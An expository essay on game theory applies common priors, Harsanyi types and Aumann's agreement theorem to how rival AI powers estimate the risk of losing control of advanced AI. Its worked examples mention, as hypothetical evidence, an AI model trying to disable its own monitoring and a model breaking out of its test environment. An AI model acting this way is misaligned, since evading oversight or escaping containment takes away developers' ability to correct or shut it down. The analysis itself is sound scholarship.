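# Non-common priors and the Harsanyi doctrine in games between rival AI powers

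## What does it mean for two powers to share a prior?

In game theory, the common-prior assumption is that all players start from the same probabilities, so any later differences in their beliefs come from differences in what they have observed. It is also called the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) gave economists a workable way to analyse players who are unsure about one another. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris found the assumption, stated or unstated, in the vast majority of economic and game-theoretic work on players with different information.

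Suppose two governments read the same reports on advanced AI. One puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. Each learns the other's figure, and neither changes its own. If they started from the same probabilities, their disagreement needs an explanation. Perhaps one has seen something the other has not, or reasons badly. But if they started from different probabilities, both may be reasoning well, and the disagreement may persist.

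The two governments are in practice those of the United States and China. The catastrophe is a loss of control, in which developers can no longer correct or shut down an AI system and it does damage on a scale no state can contain. Because the system is software and can spread through networks across borders, the country that trained it would have no special protection. This risk differs from that of an AI weapon, which one power builds to hurt the other. Each side has a direct interest in how dangerous the other thinks the technology is, because a mistake by either government would harm both.

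### States, evidence and common knowledge

The standard model begins with a set of possible states of the world. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) required each state to specify everything that any player might be uncertain about, including the players' own actions. For two AI powers, each state would specify whether systems built at full speed escape control, what every laboratory's tests have shown, and whether each government races or holds back. A player's prior is a probability distribution over these states before it takes its own information into account.

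Information then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that full-speed development ends in a loss of control, and let E be a piece of evidence, say a test in which a model tries to disable its own monitoring. The rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

The terms P(E | H) and P(E | not H) are likelihoods: how probable the test result is if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Take a government, A, that starts at 10 percent. It thinks the result has a 45 percent chance of turning up if H is true and a 20 percent chance if H is false. Its new probability, the posterior, is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.18), which is 20 percent. Now take government B, which reads the same test in the same way and ends at 1 percent. B must have started at about 0.45 percent. The test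 multiplied both governments' odds by 2.25, and it left the ratio between them where it was. (These figures, like the others below, are invented for illustration.)

A prior over states of the world includes more than the 10 percent probability of danger. The states describe the test results as well as the danger, so the prior also fixes how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Two governments that both start at 10 percent do not share a prior if they disagree about whether an alarming test is evidence about real deployments. After such a test, one government moves to 20 percent, while the other thinks the result was equally likely under either hypothesis and stays at 10.

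The model represents what a player has observed as an information partition, which sorts the states into groups of states the player cannot tell apart. Suppose governments A and B each run one secret test that comes out alarming or clean, so there are four possible states. A sees only its own result, so its partition has two groups: the two states in which its test was alarming and the two in which it was clean. B's partition groups the states by B's own result in the same way.

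Partitions also give a precise meaning to common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) gives the formal definition, which amounts to a procedure. The procedure starts from the true state, adds every state that either player cannot distinguish from it, and repeats this step for each added state until there are no new states to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state reached. With two secret tests, the procedure reaches all four states, so neither result is common knowledge. If A announces its alarming result at a summit and B can verify it, the procedure reaches only the two states in which A's test was alarming, so A's result becomes common knowledge.

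Espionage would not have the same effect. If B steals the result, both governments know it, but A does not know that B knows. Likewise, the 20 percent and the 1 percent would be common knowledge if the two sides read them out across a table, but not if each side learned the other's figure in secret.

### Harsanyi's types

The partition model set out above makes Harsanyi's problem look easier than it was. Game theory in the 1960s dealt almost entirely with games whose rules every player knew. Harsanyi thought this was a serious defect, because participants in real economic, political and military conflicts often do not know what their opponents want or have. The obstacle to analyzing such conflicts was what he called an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations".

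What A should do depends on what it thinks B wants, which is A's first-order expectation. It also depends on what A thinks B thinks A wants, its second-order expectation, because B's beliefs about A's goals will shape B's behaviour. The third level is what A thinks B thinks A thinks B wants, and the regress continues from there. If players hold their beliefs as probabilities, the first level is a probability distribution over the other side's goals, the second is a distribution over such distributions, and each further level is a distribution over the distributions at the level below. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define these objects but thought they would be of little use.

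Harsanyi's solution was to imagine a lottery before the game. In his main example, two firms compete on price. Neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out about its own. Harsanyi replaced this with a game that opens with four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and resources, and two determine how much each firm learns about its competitor. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four events, but each sees only the two outcomes that concern itself. The result resembles a card game in which everyone knows the deck and the rules but nobody sees the other hands, and game theory already had methods for analyzing such games.

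A player's type is everything the lottery assigns to that player. For a government in an AI race, the type would include how much it values being first, what computing power it has, what unpublished findings its laboratories have, and how good its intelligence on the other side is. Applying Harsanyi's model to AI powers is a modest extension, since one of his own examples is a military engagement in which one side does not know how many firearms the other has. The encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* also records that he was a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968.

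A small case shows how much work the lottery does. Let each government be one of two types, alarmed or confident, and let the lottery have these probabilities:

| | B alarmed | B confident |
|---|---|---|
| A alarmed | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A confident | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An alarmed A divides 0.4 by its row total of 0.5 and puts 80 percent on B being alarmed. A confident A puts 20 percent on it. B reasons the same way down the columns. These figures also give the second level of beliefs. An alarmed A is 80 percent sure that B puts 80 percent on A being alarmed, and 20 percent sure that B puts only 20 percent on it. Every higher level can be calculated from the same table.

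Harsanyi left open the mathematical question of whether a type can carry an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, Brandenburger and Dekel gave an elementary construction that complements an earlier one by Mertens and Zamir. They showed that a type whose levels of belief are consistent with one another determines a belief about the other players' types. The model is closed if it is common knowledge that every player's levels of belief are consistent.

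Harsanyi described this lottery as a highly schematic picture of the social process that produced the players, not as a real event. The picture is from the viewpoint of an outside observer who has all the information the players have in common and none that is private to any of them. The common prior is that observer's probability distribution. Applying the doctrine to two governments therefore means asking whether both governments' beliefs could come from one such distribution, updated on each government's private information.

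### Consistent beliefs

Harsanyi called the players' beliefs "consistent" if one basic distribution generates them all. In his notation, player i has a type $c_i$ and holds beliefs $R_i$ about the other players' types, written $c^i$. Consistency requires a single distribution $R^*$ such that, for every player and every type,

$$R_i(c^i \mid c_i) = R^*(c^i \mid c_i)$$

Each player's beliefs must be the result of conditioning the shared prior $R^*$ on that player's type. Calling beliefs that fail this condition "inconsistent" is a little unfortunate, because the word suggests that the players contradict themselves. Each player can be a flawless Bayesian even when their beliefs don't fit together.

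Such a failure occurs if A's beliefs stay as they are in the table but B thinks that A is alarmed with probability 50 percent, whichever type B itself is. A then believes that the two governments' types tend to match, as they would if both were reacting to the same danger, while B believes that the types are unrelated. No table of four positive numbers can satisfy both, because A's beliefs require the odds that B is alarmed to be sixteen times higher in the top row than in the bottom row, while B's beliefs require the two odds to be equal.

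Consistency is a demanding condition. With two types on each side, the governments' beliefs consist of four separate probabilities, one for each type's belief about the other side. A common prior is a table of four entries that add up to one, so it has only three free numbers. Consistent beliefs therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and slightly changing any one of the four probabilities makes them inconsistent. Nyarko (2010) proved in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* that, in general, the consistent combinations have measure zero among all possible ones. As the number of players grows, the dimension of the consistent set also shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the whole space's dimension. How much this matters for real governments depends on where their beliefs come from, since governments don't pick them at random.

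In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi recommended a consistent model unless there were special reasons against it, but he also extended the theory to games where no basic distribution exists. A version of the model that the economist Reinhard Selten had suggested to him makes this possible by treating every possible type as a separate player. An alarmed A and a confident A, for example, are two players, each with its own beliefs, and those beliefs need no common source. A game without a common prior can therefore still be analyzed, though some of the best-known theorems no longer hold.

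### The assumption and its limits

Aumann gave the exact statement that most later authors use. Each player i has a prior $p^i$ on the set of states and an information partition of that set. The common-prior assumption is that all the priors are the same:

$$p^1 = p^2 = \dots = p^n = p$$

Players who share a prior can still have different information partitions, and therefore different posteriors. Aumann stressed that the assumption only requires differences in information and experience to account for any differences in their subjective probabilities. It does not restrict what the players want. Morris found it odd to restrict probabilities but not utilities. The standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each decision maker. Economists readily accepted that utilities are personal but did not treat probabilities the same way.

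The assumption of a common prior also comes with a second assumption, that the list of states and the players' partitions are themselves common knowledge. A theorist needs this to say that anything else is common knowledge. In the case of the stolen test result, the list would need extra states to record whether the theft took place. Dekel and Gul argued in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that even good reasons for assuming such a commonly known model do not establish that the players have any prior over its states, let alone the same one. Two governments could agree on a list of everything that might happen with AI, and on who can know what, without ever having assigned probabilities to those possibilities before they learned anything.

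### Stakes, information and priors

Two governments may respond differently to the danger of AI even if they agree on the risk, because their stakes differ. Suppose both put the risk that racing causes a catastrophe at 5 percent and count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, so the expected loss from racing is 5. A values technological leadership at 3 and holds back. B values it at 8, perhaps because it fears what a rival would do with the lead, and develops at full speed. An outsider who sees only their conduct and assumes that B also values leadership at 3 will wrongly conclude that B puts the risk below 3 percent. Harsanyi's model easily accommodates different stakes, because a player's goals are part of its type, and the model treats them like any other private information.

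Two governments that share a prior can still reach the 20 percent and the 1 percent if they have different information. Suppose both start at 10 percent and agree on how to interpret every possible test. A's laboratories then get the alarming result described earlier, which raises A's estimate to 20 percent. B's laboratories get a long run of clean results, eleven times as likely if the systems are controllable as if they are not, which lowers B's estimate to 1 percent. Both keep their results secret. If they later exchange them, and the two sets of results are independent given whether the systems are controllable, both governments reach the same estimate of about 2.2 percent. This is much closer to B's old figure than to A's because B had the stronger evidence.

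Now suppose the files are identical from the beginning. A's analysts think about advanced AI by analogy with cases in which a more capable group displaced a less capable one, and they start at 10 percent. B's analysts think about aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers made safer by studying accidents, and they start below half a percent. Both apply Bayes' rule to the same tests with the same likelihoods, and they arrive at 20 percent and 1 percent. Neither has a document it could share to change the other's mind. Their starting figures are non-common priors, which the Harsanyi doctrine excludes. By a theorem that Aumann proved in 1976, and that Hellman calls surprising, two powers with a common prior could not disagree if their updated figures were common knowledge.

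## If two powers share a prior, when must they agree?

If two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Aumann proved this in a few lines in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and published it "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place. The result is still surprising because the two people may have seen quite different evidence. They only have to state their probabilities and believe each other, without revealing that evidence.

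In the earlier example, secret tests moved two governments from a shared prior of 10 percent to 20 percent for A and 1 percent for B. Exchanging their files would bring both to about 2.2 percent, but they can also get there by sharing only their estimates. A knows that B started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. When B announces 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, A can infer that B's evidence divided the odds by 11. A divides its own odds of 1 to 4 by 11 and gets 1 to 44, or about 2.2 percent. B infers from A's 20 percent that A's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, applies that factor to its own odds, and also gets 1 to 44.

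This only works because A knows B's prior, which determines whether B's figure should reassure or worry A. If B had started at 0.45 percent, "1 percent" would mean that B's evidence was alarming, and A should become more worried on hearing it.

### The proof

The theorem has three premises:

1. Both players have the same prior, p, over the possible states of the world.
2. Each player forms its posterior by applying Bayes' rule to p and its own information.
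3. Both posteriors are common knowledge at the true state.

Let H again be the event that full-speed development ends in a loss of control, and let M be the set of states that the procedure for common knowledge reaches from the true state. That procedure always adds whole groups of indistinguishable states, so M is made up of complete, non-overlapping groups from A's partition, say $A_1, \dots, A_k$.

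A's posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, a, in every one of those groups. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p(H \cap A_j) = a\,p(A_j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

Adding these equations over all the groups gives

$$p(H \cap M) = a\,p(M)$$

so a is simply the probability of H given M. M is also made up of complete groups from B's partition, and the same steps show that B's posterior, b, is the probability of H given M. There is one prior and one M, so a = b.

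If A would say 20 percent whichever of its groups it was in, then someone who knows only M should also say 20 percent. If B would say 1 percent in all of its groups, then that same person should say 1 percent, which is a contradiction. The argument needs the common prior only in its last line. With two priors, a is A's prior probability of H given M and b is B's, and they need not be equal.

Agreement also depends on the posteriors being common knowledge, and Aumann gave a small example in which they are not. There are four equally likely states, and H holds in states 1 and 4. A can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and B can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. The true state is 1, so A's posterior for H is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior. But B cannot rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B's posterior was 1/3 or 1. B's uncertainty about what A knows is enough to allow their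 posteriors to differ. Two governments could therefore share a prior, reason perfectly and know each other's estimates, yet still disagree.

### Watching the same incident

In *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay built two slightly larger examples in reply to colleagues who had dropped the common prior from a model of war. In the original, two countries watch a new weapon being used in somebody else's war and estimate who would win a war between themselves. The version below keeps their numbers and partitions, but the governments are watching an accident at a third country's AI laboratory, where a model broke out of its test environment.

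| State | Racing ends in loss of control | Accident happened | A's group | B's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | {1} | {1, 3} |
| 2 | yes | yes | {2, 6} | {2, 5, 6} |
| 3 | no | no | {3, 4, 5} | {1, 3} |
| 4 | no | no | {3, 4, 5} | {4} |
| 5 | no | yes | {3, 4, 5} | {2, 5, 6} |
| 6 | no | yes | {2, 6} | {2, 5, 6} |

The six states are equally likely beforehand, and the true state is 2. A considers states 2 and 6 possible, and B considers 2, 5 and 6 possible. The accident happened in all three states, so both governments know about it. Yet A puts the probability of a loss of control at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3. They differ because A has private information that rules out state 5, not because either government is biased or reads the accident differently.

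If A now announces its figure of 1/2, B learns that the state is 2 or 6, because A would have announced 1 in state 1 and 0 in states 3, 4 and 5. B therefore rules out state 5 and moves to 1/2 as well. Both governments now consider the same two states possible, and their agreement is common knowledge. The announcement step is not in Fey and Ramsay's paper, but it follows from their partitions.

Suppose that instead of talking, both governments learn that the state is not 6. A is then certain of a loss of control, while B's probability of one rises only to 1/2. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 1/6 to 1/2, even though both learned the same thing.

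In Fey and Ramsay's other example, the governments begin in agreement. The six states are the same, but A now has the groups {1}, {3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and B has {1}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}. At state 2, both put the probability at 1/3. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A had already ruled that out, so it keeps its estimate at 1/3. B is left with only states 2 and 5 and raises its estimate to 1/2. State 3 might be a world in which a certain method of containing AI systems works. A's engineers had already found in secret that it does not, so when a public test shows the method failing, only B learns anything. An outsider who watched the two governments agree, read the same report and then disagree might well conclude, wrongly, that they have different worldviews.

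The two governments would also have abandoned their first shared figure if they had simply told each other "1/3" before the public test. B would say 1/3 only in states 2, 3 and 5, so A could drop state 6. A would say 1/3 only in states 2, 5 and 6, so B could drop state 3. Both would then be left with states 2 and 5, and both would rise to 1/2. Each government would become more alarmed on hearing that its rival was equally alarmed, because their figures, though equal, had not been common knowledge.

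### Agreement by announcement

Two people who share a prior may still disagree after telling each other their posteriors once. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that if their information partitions are finite, they will reach the same posterior by announcing their posteriors back and forth and revising after each announcement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of this literature, explains why. Every informative announcement rules out some states, and there are finitely many states, so the announcements eventually stop being informative. From then on, each person can predict what the other will announce, so their posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

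Bonanno and Nehring illustrate this with two scientists who both start out 75 percent confident in a proposition that is false. Each runs a different experiment, after which one is at 86 percent and the other at 71. They email each other these figures and revise to 78 and 88 percent respectively, so the scientist who was less confident is now more confident than the other. After another exchange, both settle at 78 percent. Neither made a mistake, but the experiments and the conversation have left both further from the truth than when they started.

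Two governments that tell each other only their probabilities can also leave evidence unused. Suppose each runs one secret test, alarming and clean results are equally likely and independent, and the danger is real exactly when the two results match. Each government is at 50 percent whatever its own test showed. Announcing "50 percent" therefore reveals nothing, and they stay agreed on that number, although sharing their test results would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes the two people in one step to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their information.

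When the states have arbitrary probabilities, two different groups of them almost never produce exactly the same posterior, so an exact figure reveals everything the speaker knows. But governments don't announce exact figures. "A serious risk", or even "about 20 percent", fits many bodies of evidence, so the conversation could be slow and stop well before the two sides have pooled their information.

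Two powers can be moving toward agreement even while their announced estimates stay the same. In Aumann's four-state example, A starts at 1/2 and B at 1/3. A announces 1/2, from which B learns nothing. B announces 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. A then repeats 1/2. This rules out state 3, where A would now have dropped to zero, so B moves to 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree at step n.

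*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite list of alternating opinions, even an erratic one, could be the opening of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, as long as neither ignores a claim of complete certainty. In one example, the two agree on 1/4 through four statements and then both jump to 3/4. So no transcript of American and Chinese statements about AI risk, however long, could prove that the two governments have different priors.

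Lasting disagreement could still be good evidence that two powers have different priors. The construction behind the 2023 theorem picks the states and their probabilities to fit the list, so that the next figure comes out as required whatever an announcement rules out. We have no reason to expect the real world to be arranged like that. If two governments exchanged exact and honest figures for years and neither changed its own, a difference in priors would be a much better explanation than such a coincidence.

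The conversation might also be too long or too hard to carry out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied this problem in 2005, and Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes his conclusion that "complexity is not a major barrier to agreement". Aaronson thought this made Aumann's theorem substantially stronger, because if the length of the conversation doesn't explain why people keep disagreeing, we have to ask where differences in their priors come from.

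Agreement is harder to guarantee when more than two countries are involved. Bonanno and Nehring report a result by Parikh and Krasucki that a group of more than two may never agree if its members communicate through private messages. This is close to how diplomacy works, since Washington and Beijing each talk privately to allies. However, the individual estimates don't have to be public. Bonanno and Nehring also describe McKelvey and Page's theorem that if two governments share a prior and the average of their estimates is common knowledge, their estimates must be equal. An international panel could therefore publish one combined figure and, in principle, have the same effect as two separate announcements.

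### Do governments meet the premises?

Aumann did not think that his theorem described everyone. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. He considered this inconclusive evidence against common priors, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already believe. Governments could easily suspect each other of this. If A's analysts think that officials in B bury bad news about a prestige technology, then A can infer little about B's evidence from B's "1 percent" and has no reason to change its own estimate.

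Governments also rarely state a probability. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives his reason for carrying on: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, nothing else would matter. These remarks are about the stakes and what China will do, so an official who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent could make them, as could one who put it at 20 percent but feared losing the race more.

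Two powers' actions may not show whether their probabilities agree. Cave and Bacharach separately extended Aumann's result from probabilities to actions, but the theorem requires both parties to follow the same decision procedure. Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that illustrates it. Two detectives went to the same police school, so given the same clues they would arrest the same person. They investigate a murder separately, then meet and tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. Once this is common knowledge, they must be planning to arrest the same person. Two governments with different stakes don't follow the same decision procedure. If one raced and the other paused in full view of each other, they could still have the same prior and even the same posterior.

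Aumann's theorem is about posteriors, so it can apply even when the powers keep their evidence secret. The difficulty is working out what evidence a rival's posterior is based on. In Aumann's example, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

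Now suppose each person has four tosses, with three heads and one tail for one and one head and three tails for the other, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. The posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. But each person may now suspect that the other's posterior rests on a single toss, and may give more weight to his own. Further exchanges will lead them to agree, as long as they also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to get.

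For AI powers, a shared prior has to cover the size and quality of each other's secret testing programmes, which each side tries to hide. Published race models allow for some of this secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes firms' internal capabilities observable only after a deployment lag, to reflect the gap between what AI firms have and what they have released. During that lag, a rival has to guess how many tests the announced figure is based on.

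Aumann wrote that posteriors become common knowledge if two people tell each other their figures "and trust each other". Rivals have good reasons not to trust each other, since a government can gain by overstating the danger to make its rival slow down, or by understating it to keep its rival calm.

Suppose a confident B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is alarmed, as in the earlier table of types, and A now declares that it is alarmed. If only an alarmed A would declare this, B becomes certain. If a confident A would make the same declaration half the time, B raises the probability only to about 33 percent. If a confident A would always make it, B learns nothing about A's estimate and stays at 20 percent. In that last case, the two governments appear to disagree openly, but A's posterior is not common knowledge, so the theorem does not apply.

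*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two competing AI laboratories rather than governments. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. Because the laboratories fear losing their position in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. Disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in the evidence the laboratories share. An honest warning in a race therefore looks like manipulation, since a rival would send the same warning to gain time.

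In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. If this also holds for governments, a rival would have most reason to doubt the most valuable warning, which would come from a country that is far ahead and has seen something the rival could not yet find. Joint testing or access for inspectors would help more than a better-worded statement, because it would bring the rival closer to checking the evidence.

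A government could also make its claims more credible by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games from the study of war to a state that may gain a decisive advantage through AI. The state wants to convince its rival in advance that it won't abuse that advantage, so that the rival does not attack first out of fear. Its possible signals include tying its own hands and accepting sunk costs. Those games are about intentions, but the same idea applies to risk estimates. If A halted its largest training run, B would have better evidence that A was alarmed than any speech could provide, because A would be reluctant to give up the run if it thought the risk was low. Even then, B would learn only that A's estimate was high enough to justify the halt, given A's stakes.

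**Common knowledge.** Lederman (2017) argues that there are in-principle barriers to common knowledge even in a paradigm case of publicity, and that a variant of his argument suggests people can't have common knowledge of anything. If so, the theorem's third premise is never true, even when both sides read out their figures at a summit, which seems about as public as anything can be.

Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that posteriors must be close even if they are only approximately common knowledge. If everyone is nearly certain of the posteriors, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on, the largest possible gap between the posteriors shrinks to zero as this near-certainty approaches certainty. An honest exchange at a summit would probably come close enough to common knowledge to rule out posteriors of 20 percent and 1 percent, if the other premises held. Between rivals,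 doubts about honesty are a much bigger obstacle than the lack of exact common knowledge.

### Sharing a prior without common knowledge of it

In his earlier paper, Lederman objects that Aumann's proof depends on four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the players share, that each player updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that he knows it, and that each player updates only on true information. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions can let players with a common prior openly disagree.

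His simplest counterexample has two players, Evens and Odds, and six states. Evens has the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and a prior that makes all six states equally likely. Odds has the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Odds shares Evens' prior in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 its prior gives state 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other state 1/9. Evens assigns a probability of 1/2 to the event that the state is an even number, whichever state occurs. Odds always assigns it 1/3, because in states 4 to 6 the extra weight on state 5 lowers the probability from 2/3. Since each player's posterior is the same in every state, both posteriors are common knowledge even though they differ.

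Suppose the true state is 1. The players share a prior, and both know it. But Odds can't rule out state 3, where Evens would consider state 4 possible and so would not know that they share a prior. If Odds had the uniform prior in every state, announcing "1/3" would reveal that the state was 1, 2 or 3. Evens would then drop to zero in state 3, so when Evens stayed at 1/2, Odds would rule out state 3 and move up to 1/2. The possibility of a different prior, in states that both players know to be false, is enough to block this reasoning.

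Lederman adds that players with common knowledge that they share a prior may still disagree if they lack common knowledge of which prior it is. The usual argument for common priors is that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs. That would show that their priors are the same, but not that they have common knowledge of what those priors are.

Governments would struggle with all four assumptions. Intelligence files contain errors, so governments update on false information. An agency may know something without the leadership knowing that anyone in the government knows it. Even if Washington and Beijing happened to start from the same probabilities about a technology with no track record, it is hard to see how this could be common knowledge between them.

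Morris used Aumann's theorem against the common-prior assumption. He argued that apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, which they could not do if they shared a prior. Lederman's examples weaken that argument. Two governments that stayed at 20 percent and 1 percent after honest talks might have different priors, or they might share one and be unable to establish that they do. Finding out which would require examining how each government arrived at its starting probabilities.

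## Can reasonable governments start from different priors?

A defender of the common-prior assumption has to show that two governments with different starting probabilities cannot both be reasonable. Aumann tried to show this in his 1987 paper. He conceded that the common prior was the only element of his model that did not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, and he gave an argument for it that comes down to three steps:

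1. Probabilities, unlike tastes, should be based on information.
2. People who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.
3. If two rational people hold different probabilities, they must therefore have received different information.

If the two governments had never learned anything, they would have the same information, namely none, so their probabilities should be the same too. Those probabilities are their priors.

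Aumann thought it silly to speak of unbiased tastes, whereas people do try to make unbiased estimates, and others criticise them for wishful thinking when they fail. It also makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what to like. A government can value technological leadership more than its rival does without making a mistake, but it does make one if it lowers its estimate of the danger because it wants the lead.

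But this shows only that some probabilities are unreasonable. Several different ones could still be reasonable, just as a court can throw out a biased estimate of damages and be left with two careful estimates that differ. Morris asked, as Aumann had, why economists restrict probabilities but not utilities, and he did not accept Aumann's answer.

Both sides can claim support from Savage. His axioms restrict how a person's choices fit together, and governments that start at 10 percent and at 0.45 percent can both satisfy them. But Aumann pointed out that Savage still wanted to remove as much of the personal element as he could. Savage wrote that his view left no room for optimism or pessimism in a person's judgment, and that he would welcome any criteria of reasonableness he had overlooked. Aumann proposed one such criterion, that if it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, risk-averse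 people with precisely the same information will never bet against each other. Savage had died by then, and Aumann thought it "just possible" that he would have agreed.

Even Savage's tolerant theory rules out some kinds of government optimism. One of its axioms requires, roughly, that the probability of an event not depend on the prize attached to it. If B would raise its estimate of the danger after falling behind in the race, without learning anything new about the technology, then its 1 percent estimate partly reflects what it hopes to win, which violates the axiom.

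Aumann also had a practical reason for assuming common priors: they let economists isolate the effects of information. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, complain that a model with different priors puts virtually no limits on how different people's beliefs relate. The same objection comes up in the study of war. Hellman, following Morris, disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. Whoever is right, a theorist's need for sharp predictions is not evidence about what two governments believe.

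No two governments have "always been fed precisely the same information", as Aumann's argument requires. Taken literally, that information includes everything their officials learned at school and everything their predecessors lived through. A defender of the Harsanyi doctrine could therefore attribute any disagreement between Washington and Beijing to different information. But this explanation works only if B's history is evidence about AI, in which case A should treat B's estimate as evidence, just as it would treat a secret test result, and the two estimates should move closer together once the governments compare them. If B's history made it optimistic without being evidence about AI, the two governments have different priors.

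### The stage before information

Aumann's argument depends on a stage at which nobody has learned anything, such as the moment before the deal in Harsanyi's card game. The two governments were never at such a stage, because each already had its own history of wars, accidents and industrial projects by the time either formed an opinion about advanced AI.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considered two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the states of the world only represent what the players believe now, including what they believe about each other. The prior stage is then meaningless, and so is the claim that everyone had the same prior at that stage. On the second, the players actually have a prior over the states. Gul called this reading distinctively non-Bayesian, and found both the common prior and beliefs about one's own actions problematic under it. Aumann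 had tried to deal with the problem about actions in 1987 by explaining that the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose.

In his published reply to Gul, also from 1998, Aumann restated his principle, quoted by Lederman, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". This is a claim about what rational people should believe, so it may not matter whether the prior stage ever took place. But the principle alone does not explain what a common prior means for players who have only their present beliefs. Aumann had already abandoned another defence of common priors, an "empty shell" argument in the 1985 working paper. The economist Itzhak Gilboa reports that Aumann left it out of the published version because he had found a flaw in it.

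Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, answered an early draft of Gul's criticism by looking for a condition on present beliefs that would be equivalent to a common prior. They used one of Gul's own examples. The version below replaces the rain in the original with a method for containing AI systems and multiplies the scores by a hundred.

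| State | A's method works | B's probability that it works | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 22 |
| 3 | no | 40% | 20 |
| 4 | no | 50% | 2 |

A knows whether its method works. It does not know whether B's estimate is 40 or 50 percent, and it considers the two equally likely whether or not the method works. B knows its own estimate but not whether the method works. All of this is common knowledge.

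Both governments' probabilities are common knowledge only for trivial events, so Aumann's 1976 theorem does not rule out a common prior. But A expects the score in the last column to be 11 whether the method works (the average of 0 and 22) or not (the average of 20 and 2), and B expects it to be 12 at either of its two estimates. These different expectations are therefore common knowledge, which would be impossible if the governments' beliefs came from a common prior.

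The problem arises because A thinks B's estimate is unrelated to whether the method works. If both governments had formed their beliefs from a common prior, B would arrive at its estimate of 50 percent more often when the method worked than when it did not. So the governments in effect disagree about whether B's opinion has any value as evidence.

Bonanno and Nehring proved that a common prior exists, in a weak sense, exactly when two people do not openly disagree about any quantity of this kind. The sense is weak because the prior may give zero probability to what is actually true. In their example, one person thinks that the name Harsanyi is spelled "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees, while the other knows the correct spelling. Their beliefs fit a common prior that gives the wrong spelling probability one. Results like Aumann's (1987) require a stronger version, which adds that nobody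 has false beliefs and that this is common belief.

This restatement answers Gul's objection by giving the common prior assumption a meaning without any prior stage, but it gives no reason to think the assumption is true of anyone. In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) concludes that Aumann's defence is purely formal and proposes reinterpreting the assumption as one about players who reason symmetrically. That might fit two firms whose managers attended the same business school, but rival governments often suspect that the other side reasons differently.

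### How rare common priors are

In *How common are common priors?*, Hellman and Samet (2012) showed that common priors are as rare as Nyarko found only when the players' information partitions overlap in certain ways. With other partitions, every combination of beliefs fits a common prior.

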